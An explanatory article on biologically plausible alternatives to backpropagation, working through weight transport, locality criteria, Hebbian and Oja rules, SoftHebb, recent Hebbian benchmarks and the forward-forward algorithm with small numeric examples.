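# Biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation: how they work, how they scale, and what they would change for AI alignment

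## Backpropagation and the objections to it as a model of the brain

Backpropagation is an algorithm that computes how a small change in each adjustable number in an artificial neural network would change the network's error. Nearly all current AI systems, from image classifiers to large language models, use it to learn. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986. Stephen Grossberg, a neural network theorist at Boston University, credits earlier versions to Amari (1967), Werbos (1974) and Parker (1982) in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, a mailing-list post about the 2024 physics prize.

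Some neuroscientists objected from the start that no brain could learn by backpropagation, and their objections prompted a search for other learning rules. A learning rule is a formula for how a connection changes, based on the signals the rule can use. Five families of rules have drawn much of the attention: Hebbian rules, the forward-forward algorithm, feedback alignment, predictive coding networks and equilibrium propagation. Neuroscientists study these rules to find out how brains learn. The rules also matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because today's methods for inspecting and correcting models were developed around networks trained with backpropagation.

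### Networks, losses and gradients

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, the last layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each unit after the first layer multiplies each output from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is the strength of the connection between two units, loosely the counterpart of a synapse between two neurons. The unit then usually passes the sum through a fixed curve, called a nonlinearity or activation function. Running the computation from input to answer is called the forward pass.

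Training requires a measure of how wrong the network's output is, called the loss. A common choice is half the squared difference between the output and the target. For a given set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step against its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats.

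Gradient descent can use slopes computed by any method. One method is to raise a single weight slightly, run the network again, and measure how much the loss changes. But a model with a billion weights would need a billion extra forward passes for one step. Backpropagation computes every slope in a single backward pass. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about as much computation as one forward pass.

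People often use "backpropagation" for both the goal of following the gradient and the procedure of passing errors backward through the network to do so. Here it means only the procedure. A brain could in principle follow the gradient by some other procedure.

### The two-weight network

The smallest network that can illustrate backpropagation has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. In this example, the input is 1, the first weight w₁ is 0.5, the second weight w₂ is 0.8, and the target output is 1.

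The forward pass takes two multiplications:

- hidden activity = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- output = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The output falls short of the target by 0.6, and the loss is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

The backward pass starts at the output. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. (Many authors write this error the other way round, as target minus output, which gives +0.6.) The weight w₂ acts on the output by multiplying the hidden activity, so its gradient is the error times that activity. To reach w₁, the error must first travel back across the second connection, which multiplies it by 0.8:

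- gradient for w₂ = −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30
- error at the hidden unit = −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48
- gradient for w₁ = −0.48 × 1 = −0.48

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should increase. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.548 and w₂ becomes 0.83. The output rises to about 0.455 and the loss falls to about 0.149. The trial method gives nearly the same slope for w₁. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss by 0.00477, a slope of −0.477.

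The weight w₁ changes more than w₂ because it affects the output through a factor of 0.8, while w₂ does so through a factor of 0.5. Working out how much each weight contributed to the error is called the credit assignment problem.

Larger networks add two complications. A hidden unit usually feeds many units in the next layer, so its error is a sum over all of them, and each unit has a nonlinearity f, whose slope f′ enters as a further factor. If unit i receives the total input zᵢ and sends its output to units k through weights wₖᵢ, its error is

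δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) × Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

and the gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is δᵢ times the activity of unit j. Backpropagation applies this formula to the last hidden layer, then to the one before it, and so on down to the input.

### The objections

Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with three other models of learning and perception, including his own adaptive resonance theory. Francis Crick complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes his view that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) listed six difficulties with backpropagation as a model of the brain, and *Deriving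 Differential Target Propagation from Iterating Approximate Inverses* (Bengio, 2020) listed seven. Most of these fall into five categories.

Weight transport is the oldest objection, and Bengio traces it to both Grossberg and Crick. In the two-weight network, the error at the hidden unit was −0.6 × 0.8, where 0.8 is the strength of the connection from the hidden unit to the output. A chemical synapse carries signals in one direction, so the error would have to come back through a different synapse whose strength was also exactly 0.8. After the update above, both would have to be 0.83. A drawing in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014) shows the same requirement in a slightly bigger circuit, where three synapses on one feedback cell must match, one for one, three synapses on three different cells in the forward path. The neuroscientist Daniel Yamins told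 Quanta Magazine that a neuron may well have access to its own synaptic weights but has no access to another neuron's.

The symmetry has only partial anatomical support. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019), two-way connections are much more common in the cortex than chance would produce, but they are not always present, and where they are, their two strengths would still have to match. David Zipser and Rumelhart proposed an early solution in which errors have their own connections, and each forward weight and its backward partner change by the same amount. As *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) points out, this reproduces backpropagation if the two sets of weights start out equal, but they then stay equal, which restores the implausible symmetry.

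Researchers disagree about how serious this objection still is. Whittington and Bogacz think it has weakened, because networks can classify well even when errors return through random connections. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) describes it as the significant limitation that remains now that the other objections have been partly answered. Much of this disagreement is probably due to scale. Random connections work on easier tasks, but Bengio notes that the method still has trouble with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

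Another objection concerns timing. The gradient for w₂ multiplies −0.6 by 0.5, but the network computes the 0.5 during the forward pass and the −0.6 only after that pass is over. It therefore has to store the 0.5 until the error arrives and keep the next input out in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues observed that a brain doing this would need a precise clock to alternate between the two phases. Bengio added that the brain seems to use its feedback paths all the time, and that its recurrent connections remain in place while signals travel forward. The timing problem is worse when learning from sequences, because the standard extension, backpropagation through time, stores every past state of the network and then runs through them in reverse.

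Many of the proposed replacements for backpropagation also learn in phases. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, include predictive coding networks and equilibrium propagation among these, and propose a model of cortical circuits that learns without phases. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, makes the broader objection that engineers usually train a network before using it, a separation that is unlikely to occur in brains.

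Another objection concerns how neurons could represent the error, which can be negative when a firing rate cannot. The error must also reach the hidden unit without disturbing the unit's activity. If the −0.48 were added to the hidden activity of 0.5, the unit would send 0.02 forward and corrupt the network's output. Software avoids this problem by storing errors in separate memory, and Whittington and Bogacz describe them as the product of an external algorithm, outside the network. They divide the biologically plausible alternatives into two kinds. In one, which includes equilibrium propagation, a change in a neuron's activity over time represents the error. In the other, which includes predictive coding, separate neurons represent the errors.

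A related objection, about the signs of weights, looks less serious. Under Dale's law, a neuron's outgoing synapses either all excite or all inhibit, whereas an artificial weight can change sign during training. Etter reports that networks that obey the law can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals.

Backpropagation also makes layers wait for one another, a constraint that machine-learning researchers call update locking. In a network of 100 layers, the first layer computes its output almost at once, but it must then keep its activity in memory and cannot change its weights until the other 99 layers have computed their outputs and the error has come back through all 99. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, groups the storage and the synchrony under "global coordination" and contrasts them with the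 cortex, which operates continuously and without a common clock. As a biological objection, update locking is close to the objection about phases. Hardware designers have more reason to treat it as a separate problem, because they would like each layer to learn as soon as it has something to learn from.

Finally, the backward pass requires a forward computation that is known and differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope at every point in use. This requirement isn't visible in the two-weight network because that network has no nonlinearity. Suppose the hidden unit passed its sum of 0.5 through the logistic function, a common S-shaped curve. Its activity would be 0.622, the curve's slope at that point would be 0.235, and the returning error would have to be multiplied by that slope. A feedback path would thus need the slope of each neuron's response at its current operating point.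 Bengio and colleagues add that real neurons differ from one another, so matching the right slope to the right neuron could be difficult. Spikes are a harder problem because a neuron's output jumps from nothing to a full spike at a threshold, so its slope is zero on either side and undefined at the jump. However, Whittington and Bogacz cite work that carried the algorithm over to spiking neurons, so theorists have found ways around this obstacle.

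Bengio and colleagues also asked where the brain's targets would come from. Any algorithm that learns from labelled examples faces this problem. If a network instead learns to predict its next input, that input serves as the target when it arrives.

Nearly all of these objections are to backpropagation's procedure rather than its goal. Etter is an exception, and lists the computation of exact gradients as itself unlike learning in biological systems. Max and colleagues, however, think the brain may well run some form of backpropagation, and cite neurons that respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli.

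### Degrees of locality

Behind several of the objections is a question about which signals are physically available at a connection when it changes. A rule that uses only those signals is a local rule, but authors draw the boundary in different places. Four positions are worth keeping apart:

- Local per connection. The change depends on the weight itself and on the activities of the two units it joins. Montanari and colleagues write this as a function g(Wᵢⱼ; xᵢ, xⱼ).
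- Local per connection, with a broadcast signal. The rule may also use one number that every connection receives alike. The usual biological candidate is a neuromodulator such as dopamine.
- Local per layer. The change may depend on anything within the same layer, such as the summed activity of all its units or the error of a small classifier attached to it. No error comes down from later layers.
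- Non-local. The change depends on activities and weights further along the network, as it does in backpropagation.

In the two-weight network, w₂ is close to meeting the strictest standard. Its update uses the hidden activity, 0.5, which is present at the connection, and the error, −0.6, which the output unit could hold if the target reached it. The problem is w₁, because its gradient contains 0.8, the value of w₂, which is not available at w₁'s own connection.

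If the error of −0.6 were broadcast to both connections, the rule would use −0.6 for w₁ instead of −0.48, which is a little too large but has the right sign. The sign is right only because w₂ is positive. If w₂ had been −0.8, the output would have been −0.4, the error −1.4, and the true gradient for w₁ −1.4 × −0.8 = +1.12. The weight should then decrease, but the broadcast error would increase it. A network with many hidden units has outgoing weights of both signs, so a single shared error changes some weights in the wrong direction. Other broadcast schemes add random variation to neurons or synapses and reinforce the variations that precede better results. These schemes find a useful direction on average, but they use one score for every connection, and Whittington and Bogacz report that such learning is slow and does not scale with the size of the network.

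Requiring each layer to learn locally is a much weaker condition than it sounds. The method of local losses, for example, gives every layer its own classifier, computes an ordinary gradient inside that layer and uses the true labels throughout. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) describe it as essentially backpropagation carried out layer by layer.

### What "biologically plausible" means

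No single test decides whether a rule is biologically plausible. The phrase stands for a list of criteria, and a rule can meet some of them and fail others. Lv and colleagues use five:

1. The backward weights need not copy the forward weights.
2. Errors are local.
3. Learning does not need two separate stages.
4. The rule can run on spiking neurons.
5. Error signals have no sign.

In their table, Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between units that are active together, meet all five criteria. The forward-forward algorithm meets the first three. Feedback alignment and predictive coding each meet two, but share only the one on local errors. Feedback alignment also meets the criterion on weights, and predictive coding meets the one on spiking neurons. Calling both "biologically plausible" hides this difference.

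The scoring is also less firm than a table suggests. For energy-based learning, the family that includes equilibrium propagation, the table shows two criteria met, but the accompanying text lists three. One of those is freedom from matched weights, although these networks require symmetric connections, according to the same paper. Scardecchia uses a different list of criteria: local computation, local weight changes, little external control and realistic wiring. That list has no separate entry for spikes or for the sign of errors. A claim of plausibility therefore means little unless the reader knows which criteria the author is using.

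### The benchmark datasets

Researchers mostly test these rules on image classification, using a handful of standard datasets of increasing difficulty.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 |
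| Tiny ImageNet | reduced colour photographs | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million |

An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, and a cropped ImageNet photograph consists of about 150,000. Guessing at random gets 10% right on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Papers often report ImageNet results as error rates. The top-1 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not the model's first guess, and the top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among its first five. Some papers shrink the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, which keeps the thousand classes but requires far less computation, so the image size matters when judging a claim of success "on ImageNet".

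Success on MNIST predicts little about the later datasets. Lv and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network (one that slides learned filters across the image) with several rules, and obtained these accuracies:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 99.6% | 73.6% | 52.5% |
| Predictive coding | 99.1% | 56.1% | 16.3% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.0% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
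| Hebbian learning | 83.1% | 29.9% | failed to converge |

On MNIST, predictive coding comes within half a percentage point of backpropagation and beats feedback alignment. On CIFAR-100, it trails backpropagation by 36 points and falls well below feedback alignment. The Hebbian rule, which has a perfect plausibility score, performs worst throughout.

These figures come from one team's implementations on one small network, and backpropagation does far better on both CIFAR datasets with larger models. Tuning also matters a great deal. Scardecchia describes other work in which predictive coding matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the datasets on which Lv and colleagues found it far behind.

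## Hebbian rules

Hebbian rules are the oldest and simplest of the five families. A plain Hebbian rule changes a connection based only on the activities of the two units it joins, so no information about the task's error reaches the weights. This explains both the rules' high plausibility and their low accuracy in the comparison by Lv and colleagues.

### Hebb's rule

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Hebb put the idea in words. The usual formula is

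Δw = η × x × y

where Δw is the change in the weight, x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit and η is the learning rate. The rule is local per connection in the strictest sense.

In the two-weight network, the three activities are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and w₂ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. Both changes happen to reduce the error, because the target of 1 is above the output. If the target were 0, the rule would make the same changes and the error would grow.

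The weights also grow without limit. With an input of 1, the hidden activity equals w₁, so each presentation increases w₁ by 10%. After 100 presentations, a weight of 0.5 has grown to about 6,900. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman, 2024) describes this as a positive feedback loop in which a stronger weight produces more activity, which strengthens the weight further. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same problem as a loss. For a layer without a nonlinearity, Hebb's rule is gradient descent on minus half the sum of the squared outputs, which has no minimum, so the descent never ends.

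### Oja's rule

The computer scientist Erkki Oja published the standard remedy in 1982, a rule that keeps the length of a neuron's weight vector fixed. To derive the rule, let a neuron have inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and output y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and suppose the squares of the weights add up to 1.

1. Apply Hebb's rule, which turns each weight into wᵢ + ηyxᵢ.
2. Compute the new squared length. It is 1 + 2ηy², plus a term in η² that is negligible when the learning rate is small.
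3. Divide every weight by the new length to bring the length back to 1. For small η, this is the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy².
4. Multiply out and again drop the terms in η².

The result is Oja's rule:

Δwᵢ = ηy(xᵢ − ywᵢ)

Step 3 uses all the weights at once, but the final rule is still local because each connection's update depends only on its own input, its own weight and the neuron's output. The new forgetting term, −ηy²wᵢ, shrinks each weight in proportion to the square of the neuron's activity.

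Oja's rule also gives the neuron something definite to learn. Suppose the inputs average zero, and let C be their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Averaged over many inputs, the change in the weight vector w is

Δw = η(Cw − Vw)

where V is the variance of the neuron's output. Learning stops when Cw = Vw, which means that multiplying w by C stretches it without turning it. Such a vector is an eigenvector of C. There are usually several of them, but only one is stable. If the weights sit at an eigenvector with output variance V and some noise pushes them slightly towards another with variance V′, the disturbance grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to V′ − V. It dies away only if V is the larger of the two. The weights therefore settle in the direction along which the inputs vary most, which statisticians call the first principal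 component. If the inputs don't average zero, the neuron instead finds the direction with the largest mean square, and this may reflect little more than the average input.

For example, take two inputs that each have variance 2, with covariance 1 between them. Along the direction (1, 1), where both inputs rise together, the variance is 3. Along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls, it is 1. Start the weights at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. Then Cw is (2, 1) and V is 2, so the first averaged change is 0.1 × [(2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0)] = (0, 0.1). Repeating the calculation gives:

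| Averaged updates | First weight | Second weight | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.198 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.621 | 2.98 |
| 20 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 3.00 |

The weights approach (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1 and points along (1, 1). From a start at (−1, 0), they would approach (−0.707, −0.707), which lies on the same line.

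### A label in the low-variance direction

Now suppose that an example belongs to class A if the first input is larger and to class B if the second is larger. The class depends only on the difference between the inputs, so it changes only along (1, −1), the direction with the lower variance.

The input (2, 1) belongs to class A and (1, 2) to class B. The trained neuron outputs 0.707 × 3 = 2.12 for both. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the sum and difference of their two components are independent, so the neuron's output carries no information about the class. Any classifier that uses only this output will be right half the time. More training data would not help, because the weights have already converged to the values the rule produces. Weights of (0.707, −0.707) would give +0.707 and −0.707 for the two examples and classify every input correctly. Gradient descent on a classification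 loss would move the weights toward these values, because the classification error depends on the difference between the components.

Oja's rule in effect relies on the assumption that whatever varies most also matters most. This is often reasonable for images. The assumption is less risky with more neurons, because a second neuron, if prevented from learning the same direction as the first, would learn (1, −1), which a later layer could use. This is probably one reason successful Hebbian networks tend to be very wide.

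Hebbian rules can miss features that matter for a task, even on real data. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) found that their Hebbian network performed slightly worse than backpropagation, even when backpropagation trained its output layer. They attribute the gap to correlation-based rules failing to strengthen synapses at the borders of digits, where pixels are most useful for telling digits apart. Deng and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the features of SoftHebb, a Hebbian network, and found that these features tended to lose colour, which would hurt performance on tasks that depend on it.

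### Spike timing, rewards and contrasts

Several variants of Hebb's rule use information beyond the product of two neurons' activities. The survey *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) classifies Hebbian rules by where the learning signal comes from. The signal is implicit in the activities in ordinary and competitive Hebbian rules, while rules with a neuromodulator have an explicit signal.

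Spike-timing-dependent plasticity also takes into account the order in which neurons fire. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, typically within a few tens of milliseconds, and weakens if it fires shortly after. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this pattern in cultured hippocampal neurons in 1998. It fits Hebb's wording better than the formula does, since a neuron can only help cause spikes that come after its own. But timing alone contains no more information about a task's error than activity does. Ravichandran and colleagues cite image models that learned features with this timing rule and then passed them to a conventional classifier.

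Three-factor rules add a broadcast signal m, which usually stands for reward or surprise:

Δw = η × m × x × y

Rewards often arrive late, so many versions replace the product xy with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent joint activity at each synapse. When m arrives, it acts on what remains of the trace. In *AutoHebb* (2026), a separate control network generates m for the network that does the task.

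In a single layer, a reward is enough to solve the hard case. Suppose the neuron's output y is +1 for class A or −1 for class B, chosen at random at first, and the reward m is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the input (2, 1), which is in class A, m × y is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, because a wrong answer makes both factors negative. The weights therefore change by η × (2, 1) either way. For the input (1, 2), which is in class B, m × y is always −1, so the weights change by −η × (1, 2). The two changes add up to η × (1, −1), the direction that Oja's rule missed.

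This doesn't carry over to deep networks, where a single shared signal changes some weights in the wrong direction, as the broadcast error did in the two-weight network. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, lists "no deep credit assignment" as the limitation of three-factor rules. They can still be useful in smaller systems. In a recurrent network by Thomas Miconi, cited in the same survey, reward-modulated Hebbian learning reproduced neural dynamics seen in cognitive tasks.

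Some designers add an error signal only in the last layer, where a target is available. Inoue and colleagues train their hidden layers with a competitive Hebbian rule. In the output layer they also perturb the weights at random and reinforce the perturbations that reduce the error. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (Li and Choa, 2026) adds the term (target − output) × input to an Oja-style rule. This term is the ordinary gradient for an output layer, apart from a factor for the slope of the nonlinearity. Li and Choa tested the network only on a toy problem with ten units per layer. After it had learned one association and then a second, its output connections for the first had weakened, but its feedback connections kept a trace of the first.

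Local contrastive rules get their signal from comparing inputs. The best known is CLAPP, short for contrastive, local and predictive plasticity, which Bernd Illing and colleagues published in 2021. Each layer learns to predict its own activity for one part of an image from its activity for another part, and learns the opposite when the two parts come from different images. A broadcast signal switches the sign of the change. No labels are needed, and no error passes between layers. The criterion is also different from Oja's, because a feature can be predictable across an image without having a high variance. But the learner must know which inputs belong together, a requirement that Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, count as a drawback. (Contrastive Hebbian learning is a different method, which compares two states of one network and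 is related to equilibrium propagation.)

### Competition and SoftHebb

If every neuron in a layer follows Oja's rule on the same inputs, they all learn the same principal component. Competitive rules prevent this. In a winner-take-all layer, only the neuron with the strongest response to an input learns from it, so different neurons specialise in different inputs. Inhibition between neighbouring neurons could produce such competition in the cortex. Each weight change is still local to its connection, but the competition requires comparing responses across the whole layer.

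SoftHebb, for some years the leading example, makes the competition gradual. Neuron k receives a total weighted input uₖ, and its share of the learning is

yₖ = exp(uₖ/τ) / Σ exp(uₗ/τ)

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer and τ, the temperature, sets how sharp the competition is. With inputs of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, three neurons get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weight from input i to neuron k then changes by

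Δwᵢₖ = ηyₖ(xᵢ − uₖwᵢₖ)

This is Oja's rule with the neuron's share of the competition in place of one of the two output terms. *SoftHebb* (2021), by Timoleon Moraitis and colleagues, showed that a single layer of this kind learns a probabilistic model of its inputs. Under certain assumptions, it also reduces the classification loss without access to the labels. Some such assumptions are needed because, as the hard case shows, no rule that ignores labels can do this for every possible labelling.

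Journé and colleagues extended the method to several layers. They added an anti-Hebbian term, which reverses the sign of the change in every neuron except the most active one. They used convolutional layers, each four times as wide as the one before, and trained them one at a time in a single pass through the images. They then trained a linear classifier on the final features, using labels and gradient descent.

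The SoftHebb network reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 84.0% for the same architecture trained with backpropagation. On ImageNet it reached 27.3%, while the same design with untrained random weights reached 14.0%, so about half of the ImageNet figure came from the architecture and the classifier. Control experiments suggest that earlier Hebbian rules often learned nothing useful. With one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, a hard winner-take-all rule reached 62.7%, slightly below the 63.9% of random weights. SoftHebb reached 71.1% in the same test, and backpropagation 72.4%.

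SoftHebb beat backpropagation on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabelled photographs, by 76.2% to 74.5%. Backpropagation used only the labelled images, so the result shows the value of learning from unlabelled data more than any advantage of the rule itself. Backpropagation can also learn without labels, and the SoftHebb paper cites versions that do so and exceed 90% on STL-10 with larger networks.

### Hebbian networks in 2025 and 2026

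The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 without gradients in the hidden layers is still about 80%. The main change is that some networks now reach this level without using gradient descent to train a classifier either.

*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) describes a network trained entirely without gradients. Every neuron in every learned layer belongs to one of the ten classes, and the network predicts the class whose neurons have the highest mean squared activity, summed over the layers. The weights change only when the prediction is wrong or its margin is too small. The active neurons of the correct class then get a Hebbian update, and those of the strongest wrong class get the opposite update. This resembles a three-factor rule, except that the broadcast signal differs by class. It also avoids the problem of deep credit assignment by fixing in advance which class each hidden neuron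 should support.

The network averaged 80.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 98.2% on MNIST. These figures may be slightly high because Loverich had used the same test images in earlier experiments. The paper does not report a backpropagation result for the same network, which has 55.7 million weights, so the difference in accuracy between the local rule and backpropagation is unknown.

*Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu, 2026) describes a system whose hidden layers learn without labels. The system combines several local rules with fixed filters modelled on early vision and an associative memory. It reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average features, which needs labels but no gradients, gave 78.3%. A conventional network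 with the same number of parameters reached 85.8%.

The untrained version of this system scored 61.4%, so nearly three quarters of the trained system's accuracy above chance was present before any learning. A simpler version with only a Hebbian rule scored 71.0%. Removing the anti-Hebbian term from the full system lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, more than removing any other component.

Deng and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They turned Oja's rule into a loss that rewards similar outputs for similar inputs, and added a second loss that keeps features from duplicating one another. Their network reached 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The second loss alone gave 80.7% on CIFAR-10, and adding the one derived from Oja's rule raised this by only about half a point. Keeping neurons different from one another therefore seems to matter more than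 the Hebbian term. The method is also not fully local, because it uses gradients to train the layers within each block and backpropagation to train the output layer.

Two other networks are called "Hebbian" but get the direction of their weight changes from backpropagation or something equivalent. In Abel and Ullman (2026), *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, a weight changes by the sending unit's activity times the difference between two feedback signals, one for increases and one for decreases. This satisfies Dale's law and needs no negative firing rates. If the forward and feedback weights match, the change equals that of backpropagation. Matching weights stay matched, as in Zipser and Rumelhart's scheme, but they have to start close. When they started far apart, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.5% to 41.7% in a network without convolutions. With matched weights, a convolutional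 version reached 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network with the same number of hidden channels. The improvement probably comes from the paired channels, since the learning rule computes the same gradient as backpropagation.

*Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the highest ImageNet accuracy, 73.1% on a 50-layer network, against 76.0% for backpropagation. A competitive version of Oja's rule sets the size of each weight change, and the sign of the backpropagated gradient sets its direction. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that descent requires.) Computing a separate sign for each weight takes a full backward pass, so the method is open to all the biological objections to backpropagation. The paper presents the sign as a stand-in for a neuromodulator, but a neuromodulator broadcasts one signal to many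 synapses. The Hebbian part does contribute something, since using the signs alone with a fixed step size lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.7% to 63.2% in a 20-layer network. However, that comparison left out the refinements that sign-based methods normally use.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Gradients in the hidden layers | Final classifier trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journé and colleagues | 80.3% | none | yes |
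| Deng and colleagues | 81.1% | within each block | yes |
| Fatan Serj and colleagues | 80.1% | none between layers | yes |
| Fatan Serj and colleagues, nearest average | 78.3% | none between layers | no |
| Loverich | 80.7% | none | no separate classifier |
| Abel and Ullman, no convolutions | 56.5% | equivalent to backpropagation | yes, in effect |
| Hua and colleagues, SoftHebb's architecture | 86.4% | sign of the gradient for each weight | sign of the gradient |

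Depth remains the main obstacle for networks without such guidance. Deng and colleagues saw smaller gains as they added layers, and suspect that noise accumulates when no layer has information about what later layers need. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026), which tested networks on sound and video, found that standard and winner-take-all Hebbian rules did not scale reliably to deeper networks. The clearest measure comes from ImageNet, where Hua and colleagues compared three ways of training SoftHebb's architecture. SoftHebb reached 26.1% accuracy and backpropagation 58.8%. Their own method, which supplies only the correct sign for each weight, reached 53.7%, closing more than four fifths of the gap.

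## The forward-forward algorithm

The forward-forward algorithm trains each layer of a network to tell real data from false data. This lets labels guide the hidden layers without any error coming back from later layers, which plain Hebbian rules cannot do. Hinton proposed it in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) as a possible model of learning in the cortex and as a way to train networks on low-power analog hardware. He did not expect it to replace backpropagation where power is not an issue.

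### Positive and negative data

The forward-forward algorithm replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes. The positive pass uses real examples, and every layer changes its weights to raise its goodness, a score that is usually the sum of the squared activities of the layer's units. The negative pass uses false examples, and every layer changes its weights to lower its goodness.

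For tasks with labels, Hinton made the label part of the input. MNIST digits have a black border, so the first ten pixels are free to hold the label, with one pixel per digit and only the label's pixel lit. A picture of a 7 with the label 7 is a positive example, and the same picture with the label 3 is a negative one. The two differ only in the label, so the only image features that help a layer separate them are those that correlate with the label.

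To classify a new image, Hinton ran the network ten times, once with each label, and added up the goodness of every hidden layer except the first. He then chose the label with the highest total. *Contrastive Forward-Forward* (Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji, 2025) counts this as a disadvantage because the number of passes equals the number of classes. ImageNet would need a thousand passes per image. Hinton also tried running the network once with a neutral label and feeding the hidden activities to a small classifier, but this was less accurate.

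Negative data can also come from the images alone. Hinton made hybrids by filling the blotches of a random mask with one digit and the gaps with another. The strokes in a hybrid look normal up close, but the overall shape is wrong. Without labels, a network with four hidden layers learned to separate real digits from hybrids. A linear classifier on its last three hidden layers then had an error rate of 1.37%.

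### The loss and its gradient

Each layer turns its goodness G into a probability that the input is positive:

p = σ(G − θ)

where θ is a fixed threshold and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The layer's loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one.

A layer of two units with activities 1 and 2 has a goodness of 1² + 2² = 5. With a threshold of 3, the layer's estimated probability p that the example is positive is σ(5 − 3) = 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the example is positive and 2.13 if it is negative.

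The slope of this loss gives the change in the weight between a sending unit with activity x and a receiving unit with activity y:

- positive example: Δw = 2η(1 − p)xy
- negative example: Δw = −2ηpxy

Both contain Hebb's product xy. The remaining factor is the same for every connection in the layer, so this is a three-factor rule whose broadcast signal comes from within the layer. The rule is local to the layer but not to each connection, because p depends on the activity of all the layer's units.

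In the example, p is 0.88 and 1 − p is 0.12, so a wrong classification changes the weights about seven times as much as a correct one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an input vector of length 1, a positive example would move the activities to (1.02, 2.05) and raise the goodness to 5.24. A negative example would move them to (0.82, 1.65) and lower the goodness to 3.39.

Forward-forward learning is therefore still gradient descent, with a separate loss for each layer. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji describe each update as two local forward passes and one local backward pass. The algorithm removes only the path that carries gradients between layers. The formulas above contain no weights from later layers, unlike backpropagation's gradient for w₁ in the two-weight network.

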